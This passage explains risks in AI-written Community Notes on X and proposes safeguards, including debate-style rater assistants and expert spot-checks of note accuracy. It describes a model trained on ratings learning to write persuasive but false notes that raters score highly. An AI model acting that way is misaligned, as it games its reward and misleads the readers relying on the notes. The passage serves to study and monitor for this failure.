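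The more serious danger is that a model trained on ratings learns to write persuasive but false notes. Li and colleagues propose giving raters two AI assistants, one to attack a note and one to defend it, so that polished writing alone is less likely to persuade them. For posts with images or video, X has the Community Writer compare the post with screenshots of the pages its note cites. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than people did, but a note can still misrepresent a reliable source.

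Ratings can't reveal this problem, because raters would also score a persuasive false note highly. To detect it, X or outside researchers would need experts to check random samples of AI notes at regular intervals. If i_n kept rising while accuracy stayed the same or fell, the model would be getting better at persuading raters but not at correcting posts.
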